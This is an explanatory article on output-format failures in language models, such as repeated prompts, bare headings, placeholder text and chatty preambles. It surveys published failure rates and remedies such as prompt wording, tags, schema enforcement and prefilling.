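# Output-format failures in language models: repeated prompts, bare headings, placeholder text and chatty preambles

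## What counts as an output-format failure

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes a *prompt*, the text that a person or another program sends it, and produces a *reply* one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies and researchers run these models in bulk to write product descriptions, translate manuals or grade the output of other models, often without anyone reading each reply. Sometimes a reply looks normal but isn't what the prompt asked for. It may repeat the instructions, stop after a heading, leave a blank in square brackets where a name should be, or open with a cheerful remark to the user.

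The *requested content* is only the text that the user or program asked for. An *output-format failure* is a fluent reply that arrives without an error and either lacks the requested content or mixes it with other text.

Much of this comes from how developers build these models. They first train a model to predict the next token in huge amounts of ordinary text. At that stage a request is the opening of a document, and the most likely continuation may be another request. Developers then turn the text predictor into an assistant through *instruction tuning*, which is further training on example requests and replies. The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), which describes how ChatGPT and related models should behave, explains that language models can continue any input, but that OpenAI fine-tuned its own on conversations, in which the model plays only one participant, the assistant.

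A conversation reaches the model as a single string of tokens. Special markers in the string show whose turn begins and where it ends, and this system of markers is the *chat template*. The application labels each turn with its speaker; the model generates its own text and also the marker that ends its turn. (A wrong template can by itself cause output-format failures.)

Training on conversations produces output suited to a human reader, who can skip "Sure, here is the summary" and read the summary. A program that receives the same output will store the remark in a database, print it on a web page, or pass it to the next model as part of the summary, unless a programmer has written a rule to remove it.

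### Four failures and a kettle

Suppose an online shop has a program that sends a model the facts about each product and pastes the reply straight into the product page. For one kettle the prompt is:

> Write a 100-word description of this kettle for our product page. Return only the description. Facts: 1.7 litres; brushed steel; 3,000 watts; switches off on boiling; removable limescale filter behind the spout; cordless, on a round base; level markings in litres; two-year guarantee.

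A good reply consists of the description and nothing else:

> This brushed-steel kettle holds 1.7 litres, enough for about seven mugs of tea. Its 3,000-watt element boils a full kettle in a few minutes, and the kettle then switches itself off. Behind the spout is a limescale filter that you can lift out and rinse under the tap. The kettle lifts off its round base without a cord, so it is equally easy to pour with either hand. Markings on the side show the water level in litres. The guarantee lasts two years.

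A *prompt echo* repeats the instructions or the input where the reply should answer them:

> Write a 100-word description of this kettle for our product page. Return only the description. Facts: 1.7 litres; brushed steel; 3,000 watts …

A *label-only output* is a heading, a title or an opening phrase with no content after it:

> Product Description: 1.7-Litre Brushed-Steel Kettle

*Placeholder text* is a marker for missing content, left where the content should be:

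> The [Brand Name] kettle holds 1.7 litres, enough for about seven mugs of tea. Its [wattage] element brings a full kettle to the boil …

A *preamble* is a remark to the user before the content, and a *closing offer* is a remark after it. They count as one kind of failure here because they do the same damage, and a single reply often has both:

> Sure! Here is a 100-word description of your kettle:
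>
> This brushed-steel kettle holds 1.7 litres … The guarantee runs for two years.
>
> Let me know if you'd like a shorter or more playful version!

### Content lost and content surrounded

The reply that begins with "Sure!" contains the full hundred-word description, so the page is fine if the shop's program deletes the first and last lines. Trimming can't fix the echo or the bare heading, because neither contains a description, so the shop has to ask again or go without one.

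Placeholder text falls in between, and its severity depends on what is missing. The prompt gave the wattage, so someone could still fill it in. It didn't give the brand, so that gap is as much the shop's fault as the model's. A reply that reads "[Insert description here]" contains none of the requested content. Repeated prompts also vary in severity. If a model repeats the prompt and then writes a good description, the content is still there with extra text before it.

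Researchers already treat the two situations differently. In *templar* (2026), language models drew up standard templates for radiology reports and had to answer in JSON, a notation that programs can read. When a reply failed strict parsing, a fallback kept any complete structures in the reply and added nothing. The fallback recovered 12 calls, all to models that the researchers ran locally. Replies with no template to extract still counted as failures.

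*MindTopo* (2026), a test of how well models reason about topology, applies a similar rule in its error analysis. It counts a reply that breaks the requested format as an instruction-following error only if a fallback reader cannot recover a valid answer from it. This is sensible in a study of reasoning, but it leaves recoverable replies out of the count of format errors. Two studies can therefore report different failure rates for identical replies if one counts failures before using the fallback reader and the other counts them afterward.

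### Faults that belong in other columns

A *refusal* declines the task. In the sample dialogues of its first Model Spec, OpenAI often words it as "Sorry, I can't help with that." A refusal would leave the kettle page as empty as a bare heading would, but it happens because developers train models to refuse some requests, and clearer format instructions will not change the answer. A reply can also be perfectly formatted but get a fact wrong, such as giving a capacity of 2.5 litres. This is a content error, which a format check is not meant to catch.

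A repetition loop can look like a prompt echo, but the model is repeating its own output many times rather than copying the prompt, which it usually does only once. One model in the radiology study listed 1,719 candidate values for a single template field, of which six were distinct. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a loop in a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Severe repetition took up almost all of the reasoning, over more than 14,000 tokens, before the model stopped repeating itself and gave a short, ordinary answer. The loop added time and expense, but it was not an output-format failure, because a program that discards the reasoning and keeps the answer would have received clean text.

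A cut-off reply ends because it reached a length limit, typically in mid-sentence, and the serving software can report that the limit was the reason. A label-only output ends because the model generated the marker that closes its turn. Raising the limit therefore helps with cut-off replies but not with label-only outputs. *MindTopo* puts both invalid formats and replies that reached the length limit before the answer under instruction following but labels them separately. In the second case, the model was trying to comply. A failure rate taken from such a study therefore depends on which labels it includes.

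Provider errors are the easiest to distinguish from output-format failures. When the service is overloaded or the connection drops, the program receives an error code or nothing.

*APEX-Accounting* (2026), which classifies the mistakes of AI agents on accounting work, uses "output format failure" more broadly, for any output that lacks the requested structure or presentation. On that definition, a correct table would fail if the prompt had asked for a list. The narrower definition doesn't count the table as a failure, as long as the figures are there and nothing else is mixed in.

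### Why nothing raises an error

The software treats the echo in the kettle example as a success. The program sent a request and received a reply that is not empty and has correct spelling and grammar. The model ended its turn with the same marker it would have put after a good description, and an echo can even be roughly the right length. Nothing in this exchange compares the reply with what the prompt asked for, and unless the shop adds such a comparison, the first person to notice the failure may be a customer.

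The same problem occurs in generated code. *When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (2025) sorted more than two hundred failed attempts per language model to write software for small devices. Some failures were obvious, such as a missing library. In others, the model had left placeholder logic where it had not written a step. This code compiled because the placeholder was well formed, and it failed only when someone deployed or ran it.

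How easily a failure is noticed depends on what receives the text. A strict JSON parser raises an error at the word "Sure!", which is annoying but exposes the problem. A text field on a web page accepts any text. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025) lists an undefined output format as a defect of the prompt, because an application that needs JSON can break if the prompt doesn't ask for it. With plain prose, like the kettle description, the application keeps running, which is worse because the failure can go unnoticed.

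### When a preamble is correct

None of the four failures can be recognised from the words alone. "Sure! Here is the form" is polite in a chat but a bug when a program needs only the form. OpenAI drew this distinction in its first Model Spec, a draft published in May 2024, which described an "interactive" setting that the company was still building. The setting was on by default, and the model would then use formatting, a chatty style and clarifying questions. When it was off, the model should "avoid including anything other than the requested content". OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which announced the draft, listed the difference between interactive chat and programmatic use among ten default behaviours.

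The version of October 27, 2025 keeps the distinction (OpenAI, 2025). The model should assume a chat unless a formal JSON schema sent with the request or an instruction such as "just the code, with no formatting" indicates a program. For programs, it should output exactly what the message asked for and go ahead even if the request is somewhat ambiguous.

In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a developer asks for an HTML form and adds, "Respond with just the form, not the full HTML file, with no markdown formatting." Bare code is the right reply, and putting "Sure!" in front of it is a violation. Without the words "with no markdown formatting", the reply with "Sure!" is good and the bare code is bad, even though the request still says "just the form". By OpenAI's standard, that phrase alone is not enough to require bare code, though a developer could easily believe it is.

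A clarifying question can also be an output-format failure. If a developer asks a model to translate Python code and return only valid JavaScript, OpenAI counts asking which runtime environment will run the code as a violation. The question might be welcome in a chat, but a program would receive a reply without the requested code.

The latest Model Spec revision listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* dates from August 18, 2026. The listed changes concern teenagers, false premises, outdated guidance for older models, the limits of what models can do, and small edits. None mentions programmatic use, so the 2025 wording probably still stands. That wording describes intended behavior, and OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the spec is "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly". Some remarks are unwelcome even in chat. In March 2026, OpenAI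 updated one of its chat models to use fewer teaser phrases such as "If you want…", a common way to begin a closing offer.

### When placeholders and repetition are correct

Placeholder text such as "[Your Name]" belongs in a template for a resignation letter, but not in a Valentine's card that the user wants finished. OpenAI gives a card beginning "My Dearest [Husband's Name]" as an example of a bad reply in a chat. It objects less to the brackets than to the card being generic, because the model should have asked about the husband first. In the 2024 announcement, the bad card began "My Dearest Husband", without brackets.

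Some tests require output that a format check would normally reject. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test of 541 prompts with 25 types of instruction that a simple program can verify. One type requires a minimum number of placeholders in square brackets, such as [address]. Another tells the model to repeat the request word for word before answering it, and to write nothing before the repetition. A filter that rejected all bracketed placeholders and repeated prompts would reject correct replies to both. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept all 25 types when they extended the test in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*.

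To deal with preambles, Zhou and colleagues scored each reply in two ways. The strict score checks the reply as written. For the loose score, a program also tries versions without the first line, the last line or the markdown symbols, in every combination, and accepts the reply if any version passes. A reply can then pass despite opening with "Sure, here it is:" or closing with "Hope it helps." But a reply that breaks a word limit may also pass wrongly once a line is removed. The researchers therefore offered the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

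Repetition is the right answer when a user asks for it, and in these cases models have tended to fail by not repeating themselves. *NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models short transcripts to continue. Each model faced 80 cases in which the user had just said something like "What did you say?" or "I didn't hear you", and the model was supposed to repeat all or part of its last turn. Another language model classified the replies, and its pass-or-fail judgments agreed closely with those of a human annotator. The models passed 21.2% of the time, and 71% of the failures were paraphrases.

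Moore and colleagues suspect that developers have trained models to avoid repeating themselves, but they did not test this. Paraphrasing may be reasonable in a typed chat, where the earlier message is still on the screen and a user who writes "What did you say?" may well want it in other words. Six of the models were also small, with between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and the seventh was Claude Haiku 4.5, so the figure is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. For a program that needs a passage back word for word, though, a paraphrase is a failure, and a detector that flags only repeated text would reject the correct replies and accept the paraphrases.

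## How often the failures occur, and in which models

Published failure rates for language models range from a tenth of a percent to more than half of all replies. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers asked for and what they counted, so a rate means little without its task, models, definition of failure and denominator (the total number of replies counted). Most of the figures come from researchers who had to clean a set of replies before studying something else and reported how many were unusable.

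### Short answers

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured how often language models choose the same answer. Between July and early October 2026, Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", eight times each. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 and came from more than twenty developers. Parikh had to discard unusable replies before measuring how often the answers matched (95% of the trees were oaks).

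Parikh collected 78,708 of the 80,640 planned replies. The shortfall was mainly due to some models going out of service before the study grew to its full size. Of the replies collected, 78,348 (99.5%) contained a usable answer and the other 360 were failures. The median failure rate across the models was 0%. Four models failed more than 5% of the time: DeepSeek R1 at 7.8%, and Step 3.7 Flash, WizardLM-2 and Qwen3.5 9B at about 7% each. If each of these four answered all 768 prompts, together they produced about 220 of the 360 failures.

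The standard for a "usable" answer was generous. Parikh's cleaning program kept only the last word of a reply, so "A common color is blue" counted as "blue" even though the prompt had asked for one word. About 0.3% of the answers came from such multi-word replies. Another 0.1% repeated the category word from the prompt, as a model would if it answered "tree" when asked to name a tree. Counting both as failures would raise the failure rate from 0.5% to at most 0.9%.

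Some of the 360 failures are cut-off replies rather than output-format failures. Each reply was limited to 1,024 tokens, and Parikh notes that some reasoning models reached the limit before answering. This may explain part of DeepSeek R1's failure rate, since it writes out long reasoning before it answers, but Parikh doesn't divide the failures by cause.

Numerical answers show a similar rate. In *Machine individuality* (2026), models rated words on 14 scales, such as how positive or negative a word is. Replies without a readable number, or with a number outside the scale, made up less than 3% on every scale and less than 0.5% on average. About 75 million ratings remained. These percentages include out-of-range numbers, which are content errors, so the share of output-format failures must have been lower. But the program took the leading number from each reply and ignored what followed, so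 a closing offer of help would not have counted as a failure.

These figures are reassuring for anyone who needs a word or a number. They don't apply to product descriptions, because a one-word answer has almost no room for a heading or a placeholder.

### Texts of several hundred words

Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) asked for much longer replies in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*. Sixteen models each wrote Spanish interpretations of fifteen fictional psychotherapy cases, thirty per case, at 600 to 800 words each. The researchers judged 78 of the 7,160 texts they obtained (1.1%) to be degenerate.

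Sixty of the 78 were provider errors, in which the service reported an error; in 49 of these cases it delivered no tokens. Another 14 texts were shorter than 150 words, and four were not in Spanish. Provider errors are not output-format failures, and excluding them leaves 18 texts, or 0.25%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the most failures, 49 of the 78, but all were provider errors. Excluding provider errors, Llama 3.3 70B had the most, with ten out of 450 texts either short or in the wrong language. MiniMax M3 had seven such failures and Grok 4.3 had one. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemma 4 31B had only provider errors, and the other ten models had no failures.

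While the models were running, the researchers' program checked only that each reply was not empty, so all 78 of these texts passed. The researchers found them later by accident, as extreme values in the study's main measure, which records how much one model's text differs from the others. Removing 1.1% of the texts cut the unexplained variance in that measure to about a thirteenth. Even a low failure rate can badly distort a result if the failures are very different from ordinary replies.

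However, the 0.25% figure leaves out most output-format failures in long texts, because the researchers' tests could not detect them. They tested for provider errors, empty output, short texts, the wrong language, repeated characters, looping phrases and text that was mostly symbols. A 700-word interpretation would have passed all seven tests even if it opened with "Of course!", closed with an offer to revise it and contained a few placeholders. A complete echo of the prompt might also have passed, because the case descriptions alone were in Spanish and at least 150 words long.

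Few of the long texts seem to have lacked the requested content altogether. The prompt required an opening line naming a school of therapy. When the researchers later searched for that line, allowing for variations in its form, they found it in all but eight of the 7,082 texts that had passed. But they searched the first 600 characters, so the search would not have detected a preamble before the line.

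*The LALA Benchmark* (2026) tested 17 models on 236 questions about literary and linguistic analysis. Of the 4,012 replies, 41 (1.0%) were blank. Ministral 3 14B Base left 22 blanks, GPT-OSS 120B left seven, and Claude Fable 5 and Gemma 4 26B left six each. The researchers then ran 2,131 variants of the questions on every model. Of those 36,227 replies, 860 (2.4%) failed, and 757 of the failures came from Ministral Reasoning.

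Ministral Reasoning left no blanks in the first run but failed on more than a third of the variants. Ministral 3 14B Base went from 22 blanks to none. The difficulty of the questions does not easily explain such swings. The failed records for Ministral Reasoning held token identifiers but no readable text, which points at least as much to the software around the model as to the model. A program can catch blank replies by checking their length, so these rates are a poor measure of the fluent failures that go unnoticed.

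Neither of these 2026 studies counts repeated prompts, bare headings, placeholder text and preambles separately, so anyone who needs the rate of bare headings or unfilled brackets in product descriptions will have to measure it.

### Replies in JSON

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) counts two of the four failures separately, in a stricter setting. The study tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026. In each run, the model identified the people or things in a question, gathered facts about them, and then answered it. At each of these three steps, it had to return JSON that matched a schema, a formal list of required fields and the limits on each. The prompt contained the schema and told the model to return only the JSON, without prose or code fences. Code fences are lines of three backticks before and after a passage, which a chat window uses to display it as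 code. If a reply failed the check, the program sent back the error message and asked again, up to three more times.

Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed, or 28.2%. The causes were very uneven:

- 681 replies began with a code fence.
- 397 broke a rule about the content of a field, usually its maximum length.
- 38 returned the schema itself instead of data that fitted it.
- 9 had at least 20 characters of prose before the JSON.
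- 1 was empty.

Returning the schema is a prompt echo, because the schema was part of the prompt. This happened in 38 attempts, or 1.0% of the total. GPT-4o produced 29 of those cases in 250 attempts, a rate of 11.6%. None of the three GPT-5.6 models returned the schema.

The nine replies that opened with prose preambles made up 0.2% of all attempts. By Verma's counts, all nine came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made 502 attempts. A shorter remark such as "Sure!", or a closing offer after bare JSON, would have been counted as a general parsing error, and the only such error was the empty reply. These models therefore almost never added conversational text when the prompt called for JSON alone, but they did add code fences, which a strict parser also rejects.

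A code fence counts as an output-format failure for the same reason a preamble does. A reply whose only fault is exceeding a length limit does not count.

### Replies to other models

Failures can also depend on the conversation before the reply. Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025), in *MAEBE*, asked six models how strongly they agreed with 90 moral statements. Each reply was supposed to contain one sentence of reasoning and a number from 1 to 7. The models answered alone and in groups of six, where they discussed each statement for four rounds. A language model graded more than 237,000 replies as valid or invalid and gave a reason each time, and the researchers grouped the reasons into categories.

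Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave empty or irrelevant replies 24.9% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave replies that were off-topic or about the discussion itself 23.9% of the time. The other four models had few invalid replies. Llama often wrote that the group had agreed on an answer and needed no further discussion, without giving a rating. This is an output-format failure, but not one of the four common kinds. The Gemini category is less useful because it combines blank replies with fluent ones that missed the point.

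Those percentages combine very different situations. The sample sizes in the researchers' statistical tests allow a comparison if we assume that every missing answer was unusable. With the original wording of the statements, Gemini gave all 1,080 expected answers when it worked alone, but in groups of six copies of Gemini, 36% of the final answers were missing. For Llama, 21% were missing when it worked alone and 62% in groups of its own copies. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5 7B had almost no missing answers in either setting.

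A developer who uses Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite alone should therefore not expect a failure rate of 24.9%, and one who lets copies of it talk to each other may see a higher rate. A plausible reason is that some models stop repeating their rating once they have agreed and have nothing to add. Erisken and colleagues did not test that explanation.

### When length counts as failure

The highest rates come from an older study with a much broader definition of failure. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) gave 14 models 2,359 questions from five collections. Four collections required the model to find an answer in research papers, books, film scripts or sets of documents, and the fifth consisted of exam questions. They kept only questions with a reference answer of at most three words. They told each model to "generate as concisely as possible, use a single phrase if possible", and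 counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose.

Every model exceeded the limit on every collection. Llama 3 70B had the lowest average rate, at 13.62%. The highest printed average is 74.19%, for Mistral 7B, but this can't be right because the five rates printed for that model run from 41.40% to 63.81% and average 53.6%. The abstract also gives a rate of 50.40% for GPT-4, but this is GPT-4o's result on a single collection. GPT-4o averaged 29.39% over all five.

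Zhang and colleagues call the behaviour *verbosity compensation*, by analogy with a person who pads an answer when unsure of it. They read verbose replies that were at least partly wrong and sorted them into five types:

- *Ambiguity*: asked for the size of a dataset, a model answered "It is very large".
- *Repeating the question*: asked whether Dracula or Pistacia, two plant genera, has more species, a model answered "Pistacia has more species".
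- *Enumerating*: asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, a model listed three animals. The right answer was bunny costumes.
- *Verbose detail*: asked who ran the fastest 40-yard dash, a model gave a name and a time.
- *Verbose format*: a model added quotation marks or other symbols.

The mix of failure types varied widely. On the exam collection, 67.86% of the replies examined for Gemini 1.5 Flash repeated the question, while on the research papers the most common type was enumeration, at 47.62%. These shares cover only replies that were both long and wrong, so they don't show how often a model repeats the question in general.

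The three-token limit mostly measures length. It would count the correct and complete answer "Dracula has more species" as verbose, and pass the wrong answer "Pistacia". The limit is a fair test of whether a model kept its answer as short as possible. When the researchers inspected 30 samples from each collection, they found that any longer reply could be regarded as verbose. But among the verbose replies, only those with repetition or added formatting resemble output-format failures. Vague answers and lists of guesses are faults in the content. The rates in this study are therefore not directly comparable with those in the census, which measures something different.

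The study's more lasting result is that verbose replies were less accurate on average. The researchers scored each reply by *recall*, the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in it. This should have favoured verbose replies, since a longer reply has more chances to include the right words. But on the research papers, short replies averaged 62.76% and verbose ones 42.42%, and across all models and collections the gap averaged about 12 percentage points. There were exceptions, such as Claude 3 Haiku, whose verbose replies scored 9 points higher than its short ones on one collection.

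The most likely explanation is that hard questions produce both long replies and wrong ones. The researchers measured uncertainty in three open models and one closed model. For the open models they used *perplexity*, which is high when a model assigned low probability to the words it produced. For the closed model they measured how much several replies to the same question differed. Uncertainty rose with reply length in all four models, with a sharp increase at around three tokens.

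The researchers also looked at the probabilities for the first token. When a model was uncertain, no informative word stood out, and it tended to begin with something safe, such as a word from the question. An opening like that can't stand alone as an answer, so the reply kept growing. The researchers based this explanation on a close look at examples and did not test it by experiment. If it is right, cutting a verbose reply down to its key phrase will make it tidier but won't correct a wrong answer.

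Zhang and colleagues tried a different remedy, putting each question to a weaker model first and passing it to a stronger one if the reply exceeded three tokens. With Mistral 7B followed by GPT-4o, 16.16% of the final replies were verbose, compared with 29.39% for GPT-4o alone. Some improvement was bound to happen because each question had two chances of getting a short answer.

### The rates side by side

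*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found long repeated passages in 6.8% of the texts that models wrote without an assigned topic. These repetition loops are not output-format failures but are often included in the same statistics. The table includes the rate for comparison.

| Study | Task and models | What counted as failure | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
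| Parikh | One-word answers, 105 models | No usable word | 78,708 replies | 0.5% |
| Parikh | Same | Several words instead of one | 78,348 usable answers | 0.3% |
| Parikh | Same | Category word repeated | 78,348 usable answers | 0.1% |
| *Machine individuality* | Rating words on 14 scales | No number, or number off the scale | All ratings (about 75 million valid) | Under 0.5% on average |
| Vega-Barbas and colleagues | Texts of 600–800 words, 16 models | Any degenerate text, including provider errors | 7,160 texts | 1.1% |
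| Vega-Barbas and colleagues | Same | Too short or in the wrong language | 7,160 texts | 0.25% |
| *The LALA Benchmark* | Literary and linguistic analysis, 17 models | Blank reply | 4,012 replies | 1.0% |
| *The LALA Benchmark* | Variants of the same questions, 17 models | No usable output | 36,227 replies | 2.4% |
| Verma | JSON matching a schema, 9 models | Any breach of the schema or format | 3,997 attempts, including retries | 28.2% |
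| Verma | Same | Schema returned in place of data | 3,997 attempts | 1.0% |
| Verma | Same | Prose before the JSON | 3,997 attempts | 0.2% |
| *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* | Free writing, several model families | Long repeated passages | All texts | 6.8% |
| Erisken and colleagues | Rating moral statements, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Empty or irrelevant | That model's replies | 24.9% |
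| Erisken and colleagues | Same, Llama 3.1 8B | Off-topic or about the discussion | That model's replies | 23.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Short factual answers, 14 models | More than three tokens | 2,359 questions per model | 13.62% to 74.19% as printed |

### Why the rates differ so much

The failure rate for the same replies can vary by a factor of more than twenty, depending on how failure is defined. Of Verma's 3,997 attempts, 28.2% fail under the full schema. If a program removes the code fences and accepts every reply that is then valid, 20.0% still fail. If only schema echoes and preambles count as failures, the rate is 1.2%.

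The strictness of the task has a similar effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 15.7% of 178 attempts, mostly because its text ran slightly over limits of 250 or 400 characters. When Verma checked the same stored replies against a schema with higher limits, the rate fell to 5.6%. A schema with length limits, required patterns and fixed lists of values offers many more ways to fail than a prompt that asks for one word.

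Claude Haiku 4.5's results show that a single failure rate is a poor summary of a model. It produced no degenerate texts in 450 attempts in Vega-Barbas and colleagues' study, and it was not among the four models that failed more than 5% of Parikh's one-word prompts. But in the JSON study, 66.1% of its attempts failed, the highest rate of the nine models. All 475 of its first attempts failed because it put its replies inside code fences. More than half of its fenced replies also broke another rule, usually a length limit.

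That one model supplied 878 of the 1,126 failures in the JSON study, and without it the overall rate drops from 28.2% to 9.3%. Failures were similarly concentrated in the four models in the census, in Gemini 2.5 Flash among the long texts, and in Ministral Reasoning in the literary questions. An average over a panel of models mostly reflects which models the researchers included and how many replies each one contributed.

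A model's age and size don't consistently predict how often it fails. In the 2024 study, Llama 3 70B was verbose 13.62% of the time, compared with 32.48% for the smaller Llama 3 8B. But it was also verbose less often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were stronger models overall. Among the long texts, Ministral 14B had no failures and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B had ten.

Newer versions can fix one failure and introduce another. GPT-4o sometimes echoed the schema, but the GPT-5.6 models did not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never added a code fence, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, added one in 41 of 313 attempts. Verma cautions that the models also differed in their settings and test dates, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a new generation. Still, a developer who switches to a newer model has good reason to measure the failure rate again.

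Finding no failures in a small sample doesn't rule out a rare one. By a common rule of thumb, if *n* independent replies contain no failures, the true rate could be as high as 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For the ten models without a failure in 450 long texts, that is 0.67%. At that rate, a shop with 10,000 products could have 67 bad pages. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the 450 texts covered only fifteen cases and a failure might depend on the case.

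## Asking for the content and nothing else

The kettle prompt contains the simplest safeguard against output-format failures, the sentence "Return only the description." A developer can also use an example reply, tags, a JSON field or software that blocks unwanted tokens. Each method prevents some of the four failures but not others, and several also change what the model writes.

### Wording, examples and tags

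Anthropic, in *Prompting best practices*, its guide to the current Claude models, recommends the instruction "Respond directly without preamble", together with a few openings to avoid, such as "Here is...". It also advises developers to say what they want rather than what they don't want, and to give the reason. The shop could add:

> Our software pastes your reply into the product page exactly as you write it, so begin with the first word of the description and stop after the last.

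This targets preambles and closing offers, but the model still doesn't know the brand. The shop should supply it or tell the model what to do without it. One of Anthropic's sample instructions, for models that operate other software, includes "Never use placeholders or guess missing parameters". The ban on guessing matters because a model told only to avoid brackets could invent a brand, which is much harder to spot than "[Brand Name]".

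An example reply takes slightly more work. A finished description of a toaster in the prompt shows the model where the reply should begin and end, how long it should be and whether it should have a heading. But the model may also copy details from the example, such as adding the toaster's three-year guarantee to the description of a kettle. Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer the format, but recommends varying them so that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns.

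Tags are labels in angle brackets. Putting them around the kettle's facts separates the data from the instructions, which should make the model less likely to confuse the two. The shop can also ask for the reply between `<description>` and `</description>` and have its program keep only the text between those tags. The program would then remove a "Sure!" before the first tag, but a repeated prompt or a bare heading inside the tags would still reach the page.

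A requested JSON field works much the same way. The shop asks for `{"description": "..."}` and reads the field with a standard parser, which rejects any text outside the braces. Judging by Verma's study, that text is more likely to be a code fence than a preamble.

### How schema enforcement works

A model can fail to follow any of these requests. With *schema enforcement*, also called constrained decoding, the software that runs the model blocks every token that would break the required structure.

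At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software normally draws the next token from those probabilities. With enforcement, it first removes the tokens that the schema doesn't allow at that point. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write the rule as

$$p_{\text{enforced}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is valid}]$$

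Here $x_t$ is the next token and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The last factor is 1 for a valid token and 0 for any other. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

Suppose the schema requires an object with one text field, "description". At the start of the reply, the model might give "Sure" a probability of 60%, a code fence 25% and an opening brace 15%. Only the brace can begin an object, so its probability rises to 100%. The schema also fixes the field name and the quotation mark that opens the text. After that, almost anything is valid. "This", "Sure" and "[" are all allowed as the first token of the description, and the model's own probabilities decide between them. The following reply would pass:

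> {"description": "Sure! Here is a 100-word description of your [Brand Name] kettle:"}

It contains a preamble and a placeholder but no description. A copy of the whole prompt would also pass if it were inside the quotation marks.

Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 nano maths problems and enforced an XML format with one field for the reasoning and another for the answer. The answer field sometimes held a phrase such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a result. With one prompt, the model got 29.5% of the answers right, while its predecessor, GPT-5 nano, got 86.7%. Accuracy did not collapse with enforced JSON, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer model only for enforced JSON.

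Blocking tokens one at a time can also distort the choice between valid replies. Suppose a field for the kettle's finish allows only "black" or "stone", but the unconstrained model would write "stainless" 90% of the time, "black" 8% and "stone" 2%. If "stainless" and "stone" both begin with the token "st", that token has a probability of 92%. The schema allows it because "stone" is still possible. Once the software has drawn "st", "stone" is the only valid ending, so the field contains "stone" 92% of the time, although the unconstrained model would write "black" four times as often as "stone". Some methods come closer to the model's own preference among the valid replies (80% "black" here), but calculating it exactly takes too much computation for long texts.

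Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documents this service for 17 Claude models, up to Fable 5.1, and says replies will always match the schema, though this applies only to completed replies. Vercel's *Anthropic Messages Structured Outputs with AI Gateway* tells developers who use Claude through its gateway to check for refusals, errors and length limits before parsing a reply.

### Starting the reply for the model

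*Prefilling* means writing the first words of the reply and letting the model continue. If the shop's program supplies "This brushed-steel kettle", the model can't open with "Sure!" or a heading, though placeholders and closing offers can still appear later. Anthropic explained in an older page, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, that a single opening brace was enough to make the model skip the preamble and write JSON. Developers could also supply a preamble themselves, such as "Here is the requested summary:", and the model would continue with the summary.

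Anthropic has since withdrawn the technique, and from the Claude 4.6 models on, a request that ends with a partly written reply returns an error. Anthropic says that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most prefilling unnecessary, and it suggests a direct instruction, tags or schema enforcement instead. It also tells developers to strip any preamble that still appears, so it doesn't expect the instruction to work every time. Earlier Claude models still accept prefilling. So does any open model that a developer runs directly, because the developer controls the whole string of tokens.

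### Less varied answers

Methods that fix the format can also change the content. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (July 2026) repeated an early version of the one-word census but replaced the final instruction, "Reply with one word only", with a request for JSON, XML, YAML or CSV, or for a word in square brackets. Each of the 44 models answered 31 prompts four times in each of the five formats, giving 27,280 answers in all. No software enforced the formats.

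Parikh measured how unusual each answer was by its *surprisal*, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the answer's share among the other models' answers. An answer that makes up half of them scores 1 bit, and one that makes up a quarter scores 2 bits. The average fell from 1.80 bits in plain chat to 1.58 when the prompts asked for JSON, as if the typical answer's share had risen from 29% to 33%. The change was much larger for the prompt "Pick a word", where the most common answer, "serendipity", rose from 41% to 64% of replies and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

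The table shows all five formats. The changes in surprisal include only models that produced the format at least 90% of the time.

| Format | Form shown in the prompt | Change in mean surprisal | "Serendipity" as a share of "Pick a word" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | One word | – | 41% |
| JSON | `{"word": "<your answer>"}` | −0.22 bits | 64% |
| XML | `<word>your answer</word>` | −0.23 bits | 59% |
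| YAML | `word: <your answer>` | −0.09 bits | 65% |
| CSV | A header row "word", then the answer | −0.09 bits | 52% |
| Brackets | `[answer]` | +0.13 bits | 41% |

The falls for JSON and XML and the rise for brackets were statistically significant, but the changes for YAML and CSV were not. Parikh's preferred explanation is that developers train models to answer in JSON and XML when operating other software, and that this training favours standard answers. Ordinary training text may contribute too, since all four data formats made "serendipity" more common. Parikh tried only one wording per format, which could account for some of the differences.

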